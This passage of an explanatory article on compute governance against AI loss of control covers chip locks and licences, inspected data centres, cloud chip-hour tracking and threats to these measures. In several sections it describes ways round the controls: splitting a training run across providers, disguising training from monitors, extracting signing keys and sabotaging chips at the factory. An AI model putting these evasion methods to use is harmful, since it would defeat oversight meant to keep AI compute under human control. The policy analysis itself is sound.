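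The bill would give only limited protection against loss of control. It is meant to stop smuggling to China, so it covers exported chips but not those that stay in the United States, where most AI compute is. It would help officials find a chip but wouldn't give anyone a way to switch it off.

### Data centres that rivals can inspect

A plan that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in 2025 relies more on secure buildings and inspectors than on new circuits. As Barnett summarises it, the participating states would ban training above a set amount of compute and move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres. They would track chip production so that new chips went only to those sites. They would restrict research that could defeat the ban, such as work on more efficient algorithms or on training across many sites. Each state would let the others verify that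 it was complying.

Existing models could keep running, so the monitors would have to distinguish inference from forbidden training. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their work. Even with honest users, a 5% error rate would mean 50 mistakes a day at a site that ran a thousand jobs a day. If states stopped trusting the monitoring, Barnett proposes, as a last resort, disconnecting the chips and letting inspectors from rival states confirm that the chips have no power. That would work with today's technology, but it would end the chips' useful work.

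Military sites are a harder problem. A state may keep AI chips in secret facilities that it won't open to inspectors, and a state with no such facilities can't easily prove it. States that expect such an agreement might also stockpile chips beforehand.

Inspection alone lets other governments know what the chips are doing, but gives them no control over the chips. If a government expelled the inspectors and started a forbidden training run, its rivals would know at once that something was wrong, but they could respond only with diplomacy, sanctions or force. If the chips also needed weekly licences from several governments, those governments could refuse to renew them, and the chips would stop within a week. Inspectors would also make the licences more reliable by checking the chips for tampering. Inspections could begin years before the licences were ready.

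### Sharing the use of chips

A country that agreed to keep its chips in a few places, or to have none, could still use AI through the cloud, where customers rent chips by the hour without moving the hardware. The provider can suspend a dangerous customer, a measure Ansari rates as currently deployable. Providers could also count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

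A customer can get around this by splitting the work among providers. RAND researchers calculated that training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, could in theory have been hidden as 58 jobs of 10²² calculations each. Providers would have to compare records to notice, and those records wouldn't cover chips that companies run for themselves.

American policy increasingly treats remote use of compute as a form of access to control. The Commerce Department has new rules on remote use, and Nvidia says it is applying them worldwide. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, describes the rules as being about Malaysia and Singapore.

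Renting spreads the benefits of AI compute but leaves authority over it with the provider. A country that ran its hospitals on rented chips would depend on the provider and the provider's government for continued access. Threshold authorisation could help here too, if cutting off a whole country required the agreement of, say, three out of five bodies, including one chosen by that country. No provider is known to offer such terms.

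### Attacks on the locks, and chips without them

If every AI chip contains the same lock, one flaw in it could affect all of them. A thief who stole enough of the signing keys could license forbidden training, and an enemy who could block or revoke licences might shut down a country's AI compute at the start of a war. Governments would hesitate to buy chips that foreigners could turn off. Ansari notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for AI inspections, has no power to disable a country's reactors remotely.

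On security, Ansari replies that the locks need not be perfect, and that how good they must be depends on the attacker. Companies that want to avoid a fee would mostly look for software mistakes, which chip makers already know how to guard against. Criminal groups might try to extract keys by measuring a chip's power use. A state could cut open a chip and rewire it, but doing this at scale would be expensive. If rewiring one chip took a laboratory a day, rewiring 100,000 would take it 274 years. A state would do better to sabotage the design or the factory, so that every chip in a production run had the same hidden weakness. Publishing the lock's design would let outsiders look for flaws in it, but not for changes made at the factory. For states, Ansari thinks the realistic aim is to make tampering leave evidence that inspectors can find.

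Distributing the signing keys among several governments would partly address the fear of foreign control if at least two of them had to agree before the chips could be turned off. But Petrie and colleagues accept that states might see fully automatic enforcement as a violation of their sovereignty.

Existing chips don't have the locks, and nobody can add new circuits to them. If compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, these older chips would make up only about 2% of the total four years after all new chips began to include locks. That share could still be dangerous. The chips sold by the end of 2025 equal 20 million H100s, 200 times Barnett's upper figure for training a frontier model, and companies will sell many more before the first locked chip is ready. Until those chips wear out, governments would have to control them by tracking where they are.
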